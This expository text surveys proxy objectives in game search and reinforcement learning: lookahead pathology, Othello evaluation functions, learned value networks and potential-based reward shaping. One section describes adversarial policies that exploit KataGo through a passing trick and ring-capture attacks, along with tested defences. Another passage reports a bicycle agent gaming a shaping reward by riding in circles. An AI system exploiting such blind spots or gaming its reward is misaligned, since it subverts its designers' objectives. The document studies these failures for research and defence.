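A programmer can find and smooth a blemish, and a faster machine can push the horizon back. Lookahead pathology, in which deeper search can lead to worse decisions, is more troubling. Dana Nau and Don Beal discovered it independently around 1980, when they analysed simple mathematical models of game trees expecting to explain why deeper search helps. Beal called his result "disappointing" (quoted in Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko). In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) reported an infinite class of trees in which deeper search makes decisions more and more random.

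A small version of the model makes these assumptions:

- every position offers two moves;
- each leaf is a win or a loss for the player to move there, independently of all the others, and 61.8 per cent are wins;
- the evaluation function misjudges 10 per cent of leaves, at random, however deep they lie;
- no game ends before the leaves.

The figure of 61.8 per cent keeps the game balanced. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to wins for the opponent, so if a fraction *w* of the positions on one level are wins for the player to move, the fraction one level up is 1 − *w*². At 0.618 the two fractions are equal. With any other fraction at the bottom of a tall enough tree, one player is almost certain to have a winning position at the start of the game.

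Now take a position one level above the leaves and back up the scores by minimax. There are three cases:

| The two leaves, for the opponent, who moves there | Share of cases | True value of the position above | Chance of misjudging it | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wins | 38.2% | Loss | 19% | 7.3% |
| One win, one loss | 47.2% | Win | 9% | 4.2% |
| Both losses | 14.6% | Win | 1% | 0.1% |

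In the first case, the position is lost, but a mistake about either leaf makes it look won. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. In the second case, the program overlooks the win if it misjudges the losing leaf and gets the other one right, with probability 0.1 × 0.9. In the third, it overlooks the win only if it misjudges both leaves. The contributions add up to about 11.7 per cent, so the backed-up scores are wrong more often than the evaluation function was. Repeating the calculation for further levels gives errors of 14.1, 16.0, 19.3 and 21.0 per cent.

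A program can choose well with incorrect scores, as long as the better move gets the better score. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) therefore measured the program's choices rather than its scores, using a game devised by Judea Pearl. Each square of a large grid independently holds a 1, with probability 0.382, or a 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, with one player always cutting vertically and the other horizontally. When one square is left, the player who moved last wins if it holds a 1. The evaluation function counts the remaining 1s, which is a sensible proxy because a board with more 1s is more likely to be a win for the player who moves last.

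Nau then changed the way the board was filled and left everything else alone. In what he called incremental games, each move in the tree carries a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square holds a 1 if the values on the path to it add up to more than zero. Squares reached by similar paths therefore tend to match. The table gives the chance of a correct choice fourteen moves from the end, when one move wins and the other loses:

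| Lookahead depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, a program that searches twelve plies deep chooses moves about as well as chance. With one more ply, it chooses perfectly because it can work out the true result.

### Two effects of depth

In practice, searching deeper tended to improve play. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories played versions of one chess program against each other at different depths, and the versions that searched deeper did better. Nau himself pointed out that the most successful chess programs searched as deeply as they could, even if this meant using a faster and less accurate evaluation function. *Research Re* (2024), an older thesis on game-tree search that appeared online that year, cites several more studies in which deeper search went with stronger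 play. The model must therefore leave out some feature of chess.

Deeper search replaces some proxy scores with real outcomes, such as checkmate or the result of an exchange. But it can also make the program more likely to choose a move because of an error in the proxy, since more leaves have badly wrong scores and minimax picks out extreme scores at every level. In a lost position with two moves, a 10 per cent error rate gives a 19 per cent chance that at least one move looks winning. With thirty moves, the chance is 96 per cent. The opponent's choices select errors in the other direction, which offsets some of this effect, but not enough in Nau's model.

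The model contains only the second effect until the search reaches the end of the game, because leaves at every depth are equally unreliable and none is a finished game. Under the same assumptions, searching one ply deeper helps if the evaluation function's error rate at the new leaves is below about 8.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent a ply earlier. The proxy therefore has to make roughly 15 per cent fewer errors one ply deeper to offset the selection.

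Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argued that the pathology disappears if deeper searches reach positions where errors are less likely, even if the tree has no other special properties. Nau had apparently shown the opposite, since counting 1s becomes much more accurate as Pearl's game goes on, yet deeper search still made choices worse. But his figures suggest that the rate of improvement matters. A one-ply search chooses wrongly 39.9 per cent of the time fourteen moves from the end and 38.4 per cent of the time thirteen moves from the end. The error rate falls faster later in the game, from 15.1 per cent five moves from the end to 9.8 per cent four moves from the end. Deeper search does help in that late phase. Five moves from the end, it chooses correctly 84.9 per cent of the time at a depth of one and 89.3 per cent at a depth of three.

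It is less clear whether chess evaluations improve fast enough. Experts Nau consulted, including Thompson, did not think this was why chess escapes pathology, and evaluation functions of the time were notoriously poor in endgames. But an evaluation function can become more reliable over a few plies without improving over the whole game, for instance because a deeper leaf comes after an exchange instead of in the middle of it.

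*Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) gives a different explanation as the most common view, that neighbouring positions in real games have similar values, and lists Nau and Pearl among those who proposed it. For example, a chess player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most sensible moves. Nau's incremental games support this explanation directly, because the pathology disappeared when he changed only how similar the values of neighbouring positions were.

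The binary tree shows why it helps when neighbouring leaves have similar values. Suppose that the four leaves two plies below a position all have the same true value, and that such groups are wins or losses equally often. The evaluation function still misjudges each leaf 10 per cent of the time. After one level of minimax the average error is still 10 per cent, but it is 19 per cent for lost positions and 1 per cent for won ones. A second level reduces the average to 2.8 per cent. A single wrong leaf now seldom changes the result, because the function usually judges its neighbours correctly. Complete agreement is an extreme case. The choice of move within such a group makes no difference, so the program benefits only when it compares one group with another.

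Pathology is also less of a risk in games that can end early. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a 1985 paper that went online much later, tested one game-playing program with two evaluation functions. The program behaved pathologically when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels. Chess is closer to the second case because checkmate can come early, so a search can find real outcomes well before it reaches the end of most lines.

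Graded values may matter too. In *Is real-valued minimax pathological?* (2006), Luštrek, Gams and Bratko reported that a model whose true values and estimates were both real numbers, instead of wins and losses, was not pathological, even without assuming that neighbouring positions have similar values. One possible reason is that a small error in a graded score changes the choice only when two moves are nearly equal, so the mistake does little harm. If every position is either won or lost, any error that changes the choice can lose the game.

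Several of these conditions can vary together, and in *When is it better not to look ahead?* Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tried to separate them with simulations. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology was worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with only a few possible scores. Each of these makes the search more likely to select errors or makes errors harder to correct. Deeper search helps in the opposite conditions, or when it can reach real outcomes.

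### Pathology outside the models

Chess generally meets the favourable conditions, but not in every position. Nau and colleagues also examined two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. All three games contained situations where looking further ahead led to worse choices. In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau concluded that even games without overall pathology probably have pathological parts in their game trees, and proposed a search designed to avoid them. Results averaged over many games, such as those from Thompson's matches, can hide these parts.

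Pathology is a bigger problem when there is no opponent. *Thinking Too Much*, a study of route-finding programs, describes it as a practical problem, whereas researchers studying minimax had mostly tried to explain why it appeared in theory but not in practice. A route-finder picks the path with the lowest estimated cost, so it tends to favor paths whose cost it has underestimated, with no opponent's choices to offset this bias.

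Many game programs no longer use plain minimax. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go, builds its tree one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of average score so far and a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it scores that position, adds it to the tree and updates the averages along the path. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT, the most widely used version, could also choose worse moves with more search.

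They invented a family of games in which every position is a win or a loss, and a single number, the critical rate, sets how easily a player can lose a winning position. In such a position, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. At a rate of 0 every move keeps the win, and at 1 only one does.

With a critical rate of 1, averaging can mislead the search even if the evaluation function is perfect. For example, the first player in a game with two moves per position might have to choose between a winning move and a losing one. One ply down, every position on the winning side of the tree is a win for that player, and none on the losing side is. The shares of wins on the two sides are 100 and 50 per cent after two plies, 50 and 25 after three, and 75 and 62.5 after four, so the gap halves with every ply. A search that spreads its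 effort evenly over the tree collects more and more positions from the deep levels, where the shares are close, so the difference between its averages shrinks.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this produces pathology, but only if the search explores extremely evenly. For a tree of 10,000 positions, their theorem requires an exploration bonus weight of at least about 233,000, in a game where the true values are just +1 and −1. Their experiments, which are more informative, used 500 games for each setting, up to fifty plies deep, and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices at every exploration weight, number of moves and evaluation function they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. Minimax also became pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates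 of 0.7 and above.

The evaluation function in these experiments gave finely graded scores, which Nau and colleagues had found to protect against deeper search choosing worse moves. This protection is evidently not enough when the true values are only wins and losses and a single move so often changes a win to a loss or a loss to a win.

Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled large numbers of chess positions, using the engine Stockfish to decide who was winning, and found that the critical rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 per cent of them. Yet chess programs play better when they search deeper. The measure may overstate the critical rate, since it ignores draws and counts any change in which side Stockfish prefers, even slightly. A blunder in chess also usually loses material within a few plies, so a deeper search gets more reliable scores to work with. In the invented games, the evaluation function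 is as unreliable after a blunder as before it, no matter how deep the search goes.

Their paper leaves open whether UCT becomes pathological in real applications. They advise users to plot the accuracy of UCT's decisions against the amount of search before relying on the algorithm.

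## From 1982: Fitting the evaluation to the results of games

A chess program counts pieces because the win is usually too far away to find. Othello programs also need a substitute for the final result. The player with more discs at the end wins, but programs that try to maximize their disc count from the start play badly. Programmers first replaced the count with better formulas of their own, and later with evaluation functions fitted to the results of games.

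Othello players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. Discs never leave the board. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and most games last until the board is full.

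### Counting discs too early

*A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1982) describes a program named Iago and calls the strategy of capturing the most discs each turn "a miserable failure". In a January 1981 tournament, a program named The Moor led Iago 32 discs to 2 after thirty moves but lost 51–13. The Moor probably did not follow a pure disc-counting strategy, but Rosenbloom thought it was greedy enough to show what goes wrong with one.

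Iago could turn those 32 discs back over. The lead also left The Moor short of moves, because each move must trap opposing discs and only two of Iago's were on the board. Iago could repeatedly force it to choose among bad moves.

The opposite strategy, keeping as few discs as possible, isn't reliable either. In one position that Rosenbloom reproduces, Black has 7 discs to White's 39, but only two legal moves, and both let White take a corner. Corners matter because the opponent can't trap a disc there, so its owner keeps it for the rest of the game and can use it to protect its neighbours.

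An early version of Iago gave each square a fixed value, with corners worth the most. It was competitive with other programs but lost 43–21 to Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion, who at one point made six moves in a row because Iago had no legal reply. Scoring discs by position was a better guide than counting them, but it still left out mobility.

The later Iago scored a position after *n* moves as

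(312 + 6.24n)E + 36I + (50 + 2n)C + 99P,

with the weight on C changing to 75 + n after move 25. E and I measure stability, meaning discs that the opponent can never turn over, along the edges and in the interior. C is current mobility, and P is potential mobility, which covers features such as discs next to empty squares that could give the opponent moves later. All four run from −1000 to 1000. At move 20 their weights are about 437, 36, 90 and 99.

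This formula does not include the current disc count. Until around move 46, Iago relied on stability, which counts discs that are certain to last, and mobility, which helps a player force the opponent to give up good squares. It then switched to the true objective, because it could search to the end of the game and find out which moves won. From about move 48, it could also find the move with the largest final margin.

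Iago also measured mobility relative to the total number of moves available:

C = 1000(p − o)/(p + o + 2)

Here *p* and *o* are counts for the player and the opponent, with squares open to only one side counting double. A lead of 4 to 1 scores 428, while a lead of 15 to 11 scores only 142, even though the difference is larger. A player with only one move has to make it, even if it is a bad one.

This version won all eight of its games in the 1981 tournament. Search depth does not seem to have decided such tournaments. The previous year, the two worst programs searched seven or eight plies, while the better ones searched only four or five. This is weak evidence because there were so few programs, but it fits the earlier finding that deeper search also selects for errors in the proxy.

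### A score that should not change

Rosenbloom admitted that Iago sometimes overvalued access to a corner. In a position he constructed, White can take one corner, but doing so would almost certainly give Black the other three sides of the board. Iago examined each edge separately, so it scored the position as very good for White. The score would stay high until White took the corner, then drop sharply.

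In 1986 Jens Christensen and Richard Korf proposed a criterion for detecting this kind of fault. A good evaluation function should equal the result when the game is over and stay constant under best play. The optimal value V* has both properties, since a best move never changes it. If a score changes while both sides play perfectly, at least one of the scores before and after the change was wrong.

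In Othello, the disc count gives the correct result at the end of the game but can fluctuate widely during play. The number of squares on the board never changes, but it doesn't indicate who won. A function that satisfied both conditions in every position would be V*.

No practical function meets this criterion, but it gives programmers an error they can measure without asking an expert. They can compare the score of a position with the score several good moves later and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. But nobody knows the best moves, so the program has to use the moves its own search picks.

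### Estimating the chance of winning

Rosenbloom had chosen Iago's weights from opinions about what mattered, then played a few variants against one another and kept the best. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan replaced this method with statistics in their program BILL, described in *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988). They labelled positions as won or lost by how the game ended, and had the program estimate the probability of winning from each position's features.

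The method assumes that the features follow one multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) in won positions and another in lost ones. The program estimates the features' averages, spreads and correlations in each group, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a new position belongs to the won group.

Correlations enter the calculation directly, so two overlapping features no longer count in full. For illustration, take two measures of mobility with a standard deviation of 1. Each averages +0.5 in won positions and −0.5 in lost ones, wins and losses are equally common, and within each group the two measures have a correlation of 0.83. The logarithm of the odds of winning is then

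(x + y)/1.83,

where *x* and *y* are the two measures. If both equal 1, the chance of winning is 75 per cent. Treating them as independent would give x + y, and a chance of 88 per cent. The divisor is the same factor by which separately fitted weights overstated Slater's two features.

If the spreads or correlations differ between won and lost positions, the formula gains terms in x², y² and xy. How much one feature counts can then depend on the value of another, as it could in Samuel's signature tables. Lee and Mahajan's method needs much less data than a table with an entry for every combination. With four features, it estimates fourteen numbers for won positions and fourteen for lost ones. But it assumes that the features are normally distributed, which is only roughly true of real features.

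BILL learned a separate evaluation function for each move from about the 25th on. Separate functions had caused trouble in Berliner's backgammon program, where the score could jump at the boundary between two of them. A probability of winning means the same thing at every stage of the game, so scores from neighbouring functions are at least on the same scale. Lee and Mahajan reported that BILL played much better with the new method than its previous version, which used a weighted sum and was already one of the strongest programs.

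A probability of winning makes sense even in a game without dice, where every position is already won, lost or drawn, because the program evaluates a position only by its features. Positions with the same features can have different results. If 70 of 100 such positions turned out to be wins, 70 per cent is a sensible score for the next one. *A Generalized Linear Evaluation Model* (Buro, 2002) lists the probability of winning among the quantities an evaluation function can usefully estimate, "even in deterministic games". Buro's Othello program, Logistello, used an evaluation tuned by machine learning and beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 in 1997.

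### Learning from later predictions

The result of a game is a noisy label for the positions that led to it. In backgammon, a player with a 60 per cent chance of winning will lose four games in ten, often because of the dice. A program that labels every position with the final result needs many games to average out this noise.

Temporal-difference learning uses the program's own later estimates as well. After each move, it changes the estimate for the earlier position by a fraction of the difference between the two:

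new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 60 per cent, and after a move and a reply it estimates 80 per cent. If α is 0.1, the earlier estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the later one, to 62 per cent. The program uses the actual result directly only to correct its estimate for the last position in the game, where the result takes the place of the next estimate. In later games it uses that improved estimate to correct the one before it, so over many games the results affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

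Samuel's checkers program learned in a similar way, but needed its fixed piece term to keep it from learning something useless. Here the final result prevents this, because a score that never changed would be wrong at the end of every game. But if the later estimate is wrong, the earlier one moves towards the error until better information arrives from the end of the game.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM used this method to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with a neural network as its evaluation function. The program learned by playing against itself and reached master level. *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello* describes an attempt to apply the same method to Othello that required extra work on the network's design.

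AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, again used the final result as its label. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in much the same way. Its neural network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose moves while the program plays against itself. Training then adjusts the policy head to match the moves the search preferred, and the value head to predict who won.

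KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board. A programmer in the 1970s might have put a similar estimate into the evaluation function. KataGo uses these predictions only to help the network learn faster, not to choose moves, so the program cannot end up choosing moves to maximize a mistaken prediction.

### Material and mobility inside a learned network

AlphaZero learned chess without being given piece values or a count of legal moves. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts in its network at successive stages of training, partly by trying to predict its value estimates from human-defined features. Material predicted the estimates early in training, and mobility and king safety became useful later. The piece values implied by the estimates settled close to the ones chess players use.

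Slater's master games left open whether mobility was correlated with winning only because better players tended to have more of it. AlphaZero's training games help answer this because both sides used the same network, so differences in skill cannot explain the link. The finding is still a correlation, and does not show that a program would win more by maximising mobility.

A network can also contain a better answer than the one it gives. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, by converting the activity of each layer into a choice of move. Later layers generally played better, but in some puzzles a middle layer had the correct move and the final output was wrong.

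The network's lookahead was working normally in these positions, but a learned preference for safe moves overrode it. When the researchers weakened that preference by changing the network's internal activity, the network solved most of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. Safe moves are usually good, so the preference works as a proxy inside the network, and it can determine the move even after the network has found the exact answer.

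The training target would have put nearly all its weight on the correct move, so it does not explain the error. A better target therefore does not guarantee that the network will stop relying on rules of thumb. But the network chose these moves without search, and a search could still find the move it rejected.

### Won positions

Even if a learned evaluation estimates winning chances accurately, a program that maximises them will make moves that look odd to a human player. If one move in Go wins 99 per cent of the time, by about two points, and another wins 97 per cent of the time, by about twenty, the program chooses the first. It gives up territory when it is ahead to make the win safer, and takes large risks when it is behind, because losing by fifty points counts the same as losing by one.

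This is correct play if winning is the true objective, but people often want more than a win. In Rosenbloom's day, Othello ratings depended on the margin of victory. A player rated 200 points above her opponent was expected to win by 20 discs, and her rating fell if she won by only 34–30. For a player who cares about her rating, the probability of winning is only a proxy.

Winning chances can also give too little guidance. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a network to predict the winning chances that the chess engine Stockfish assigns to each move, and had it play without search. In overwhelmingly won positions, many moves had equally high predicted chances, so the network could switch between plans without completing any. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

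This is the same problem the ten-ply chess program had when it scored every opening move 0, but near the end of the game. If ten moves all have true winning chances between 99.5 and 100 per cent, and the network's typical error is one percentage point, its ranking of them is mostly noise. Each move keeps the win, but a long enough series of such moves leads to a draw by repetition or by the rule that limits moves without progress. The estimate for each move depends on the player going on to win, which won't happen if the program keeps choosing this way.

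A common remedy is to make early wins worth slightly more. If a win loses 1 per cent of its value for every move it takes, mate in five moves is worth 0.95 and mate in thirty is worth 0.74. This rewards progress, but the program will also choose an 80 per cent chance of mate in five, worth 0.76, over a certain mate in thirty. Speed is now a second proxy, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give it.

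### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo plays Go far better than any human, so its estimates of winning chances must be good in most positions it meets. Wang and colleagues looked for positions where those estimates were poor by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

The adversary learned much as KataGo does, except that its search ran KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. In ordinary self-play, a program's search can assume that the opponent chooses moves the same way the program does. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo without search, then moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

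The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. It scattered stones through an area that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the area did not count under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

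They repeated the attack on this protected version and got a different adversary. It lets KataGo build a group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo fails to defend the group although a human would see the danger. The table gives the adversary's results against the unprotected version of KataGo, where visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move:

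| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search clearly helps, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each and could differ by chance. But it is a slow defence. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, while KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

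Amateurs easily beat the adversary. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

For most of each lost game, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A search that reaches the capture corrects the estimate, but if the network evaluates the ring as safe, Monte Carlo tree search is unlikely to examine the lines that lead to its capture.

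KataGo's value head learned from games the program played against itself. It can be accurate on average in those games and still be badly wrong about positions that rarely occur in them. An opponent who looks for such positions can make them occur often. Human players had exploited Samuel's checkers program in the same way, but they could find its weaknesses in ordinary play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before a learning program found it.

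### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version. Still using rings, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent when KataGo used 100,000.

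Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. They had reason for optimism because Go allows an attacker only a limited set of moves, KataGo has strength to spare, and a person can teach a beginner to defend a ring.

Their second defence was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained until it beat the new KataGo or used up its computing budget. The final KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against, so they tested it against new ones.

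For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. They changed the type of network because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on a large ring.

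The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defence. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work. FAR.AI is a non-profit institute that employed several of the researchers.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
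| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from both attacks that beat the December version, but another variation of the ring still beat it in most games. To a human, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

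In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo misjudged the result even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Beyond the Board* compared some of these attacks to the horizon effect, suggesting that the collapse comes too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This explanation fits some attacks better than others. Raising KataGo's visits from 512 to 4,096 nearly eliminated the separately trained adversary's wins, but other ring attacks still succeeded at 65,536 visits, so a modestly larger search does not always prevent them.

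The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. The separately trained adversary never did well against deeper search, and the last adversary in the nine-round series used about 26 per cent as much computing as the program it attacked. Once the defender had seen an attack, defending against it took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took eighteen times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to find varied attacks might eventually produce a program with no exploitable weaknesses.

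They also conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, since the transformer lost to rings too. However, their transformer was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents with its own blind spots has little chance to discover them. Training against varied opponents might help, but they did not test it.

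KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network is significantly stronger at about the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. This is a vendor's account, and it covers only ordinary play. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to test the new one against freshly trained adversaries before assuming that it can evaluate a ring correctly.

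## From 1999: Rewards designed for agents that plan only a few steps

A designer can build the proxy into the reward function, rather than into the scores for positions where a search stops, so that the agent gets some reward for each step of progress. This is called reward shaping, and it is common in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

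Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program that starts out steering at random has little chance of reaching a distant goal, so they added a reward for riding towards it. They say, in a passage Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that they did not penalise riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

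### Charging for retreat

The obvious repair is to take the reward back when the bicycle retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how much to take back. The designer gives each state *s* a potential, Φ(s), which is higher for states that look more promising. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns a bonus on top of the true reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

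Here γ is the discount factor. A reward that comes one step later is worth only γ times as much to the agent.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal. Over one lap, its distance from the goal goes from 100 metres to 90, 80, 90 and back to 100. The potential is how many metres closer to the goal the bicycle is than at the start. The last column shows each bonus discounted to the start of the lap.

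| Step | Potential before and after | Reward for progress only | Potential-based bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 10, 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.70 |
| 3 | 20, 10 | 0 | −10.1 | −9.90 |
| 4 | 10, 0 | 0 | −10.0 | −9.70 |

The original reward pays 20 points for every lap, for as long as the bicycle keeps circling. The potential-based bonus pays exactly nothing.

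The γ in the formula is necessary. If the bonus were simply Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent would earn 10, 10, −10 and −10 over the lap. These add up to zero, but the gains come before the losses, so an agent that discounts later rewards would value the lap at about 0.4 and still have a small reason to ride in circles.

The same cancellation happens on every path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

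(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. On an endless path, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), as long as the potentials are bounded. This total is the same for every path from the same start, so the path that was best under the true reward is still best.

If the task can end, the final state needs a potential of zero, or the agent keeps part of the bonus. A chess program that earned 9 points for winning a queen and kept them after checkmate would prefer a mate with an extra queen to a mate without one.

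Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Any bonus for moving between states that does not have this form can change the best behaviour in some environment, and they traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses. In a single known environment, more changes are harmless. For instance, a further penalty on an action that is already worse than the alternatives makes no difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. (A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each state.)

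### The same choices as a score at the leaves

An agent with limited lookahead adds up rewards for only a few steps, so the cancellation is incomplete. After three steps, the bonuses add up to

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The first term is a score for the state where the plan stops, which is what an evaluation function supplies. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, used this to prove that the two methods are equivalent. Let *L* be any evaluation function, and let the agent plan *H* steps ahead. If it adds *L* only at the leaves, it values a path at

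(discounted true rewards) + γᴴL(s_H).

If it instead uses *L* as a potential and receives the bonus at each step, it values the same path at

(discounted true rewards) + γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀).

All the paths the agent compares start from its current state, so L(s₀) is the same for all of them and cannot affect the choice. A chess program that scores material at the leaves will therefore rank plans the same way as one that gains 3 points when it captures a knight and loses 3 when its own knight is captured.

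The equivalence also explains how shaping can help an agent without changing the best behaviour. When γ is 0.99, the weight γᴴ on the final state is 0.92 for a plan of eight steps, 0.37 for a hundred steps and 0.007 for five hundred. The potential therefore strongly affects a short-sighted agent's choices but has almost no effect on an agent that looks far enough ahead.

The ideal potential is V*, the value of each state under an optimal policy. With V* at the leaves and an accurate model of the environment, a planner needs only one step of lookahead. It picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus γV*(s′), which is optimal by definition. But computing V* for every state already requires solving the task.

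Shaping offers less to some programs that learn without planning. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. The paper also proves that for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, the bonus does not change the average adjustment but can make individual adjustments noisier.

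### The optimal reward problem

Potential-based shaping is safe for a perfect planner, but that does not make it the most useful reward for a limited one. Sorg and colleagues proposed in 2010 that a designer should keep two reward functions. One measures the true objective, and the designer uses it to judge the agent. The agent plans with the other. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent's reward so that the designer's total comes out highest:

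R* = the R that maximises E[designer's total reward when the agent plans with R].

The best candidate reward can't do worse than the true reward, as long as the true reward is one of the candidates. But finding the best candidate can take a lot of computation. In the 2010 experiments, Sorg and colleagues ran the agent with many candidate rewards and measured how well each run turned out. The method therefore suits problems where the designer can measure the true objective afterwards but the agent cannot foresee it.

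This is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, except that the designer keeps the agent's planning method and varies only its reward. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), notes that a reward of 0 for one prescribed action in each state and −1 for every other action makes even a one-step planner follow any policy the designer chooses. This reward specifies every action, so the agent has nothing to work out. Sorg's own rewards give the agent less guidance than this, but more than a reward for reaching the goal, which leaves all the planning to the agent.

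The worm-hunting bird described earlier was the first test. Each of the three rows in its grid is a dead-end corridor, and when the bird eats the worm at the end of one, a new worm appears at the end of another. To help a bird that cannot plan far enough to reach a worm, Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that it had not taken recently:

bonus = 1 − 1/c

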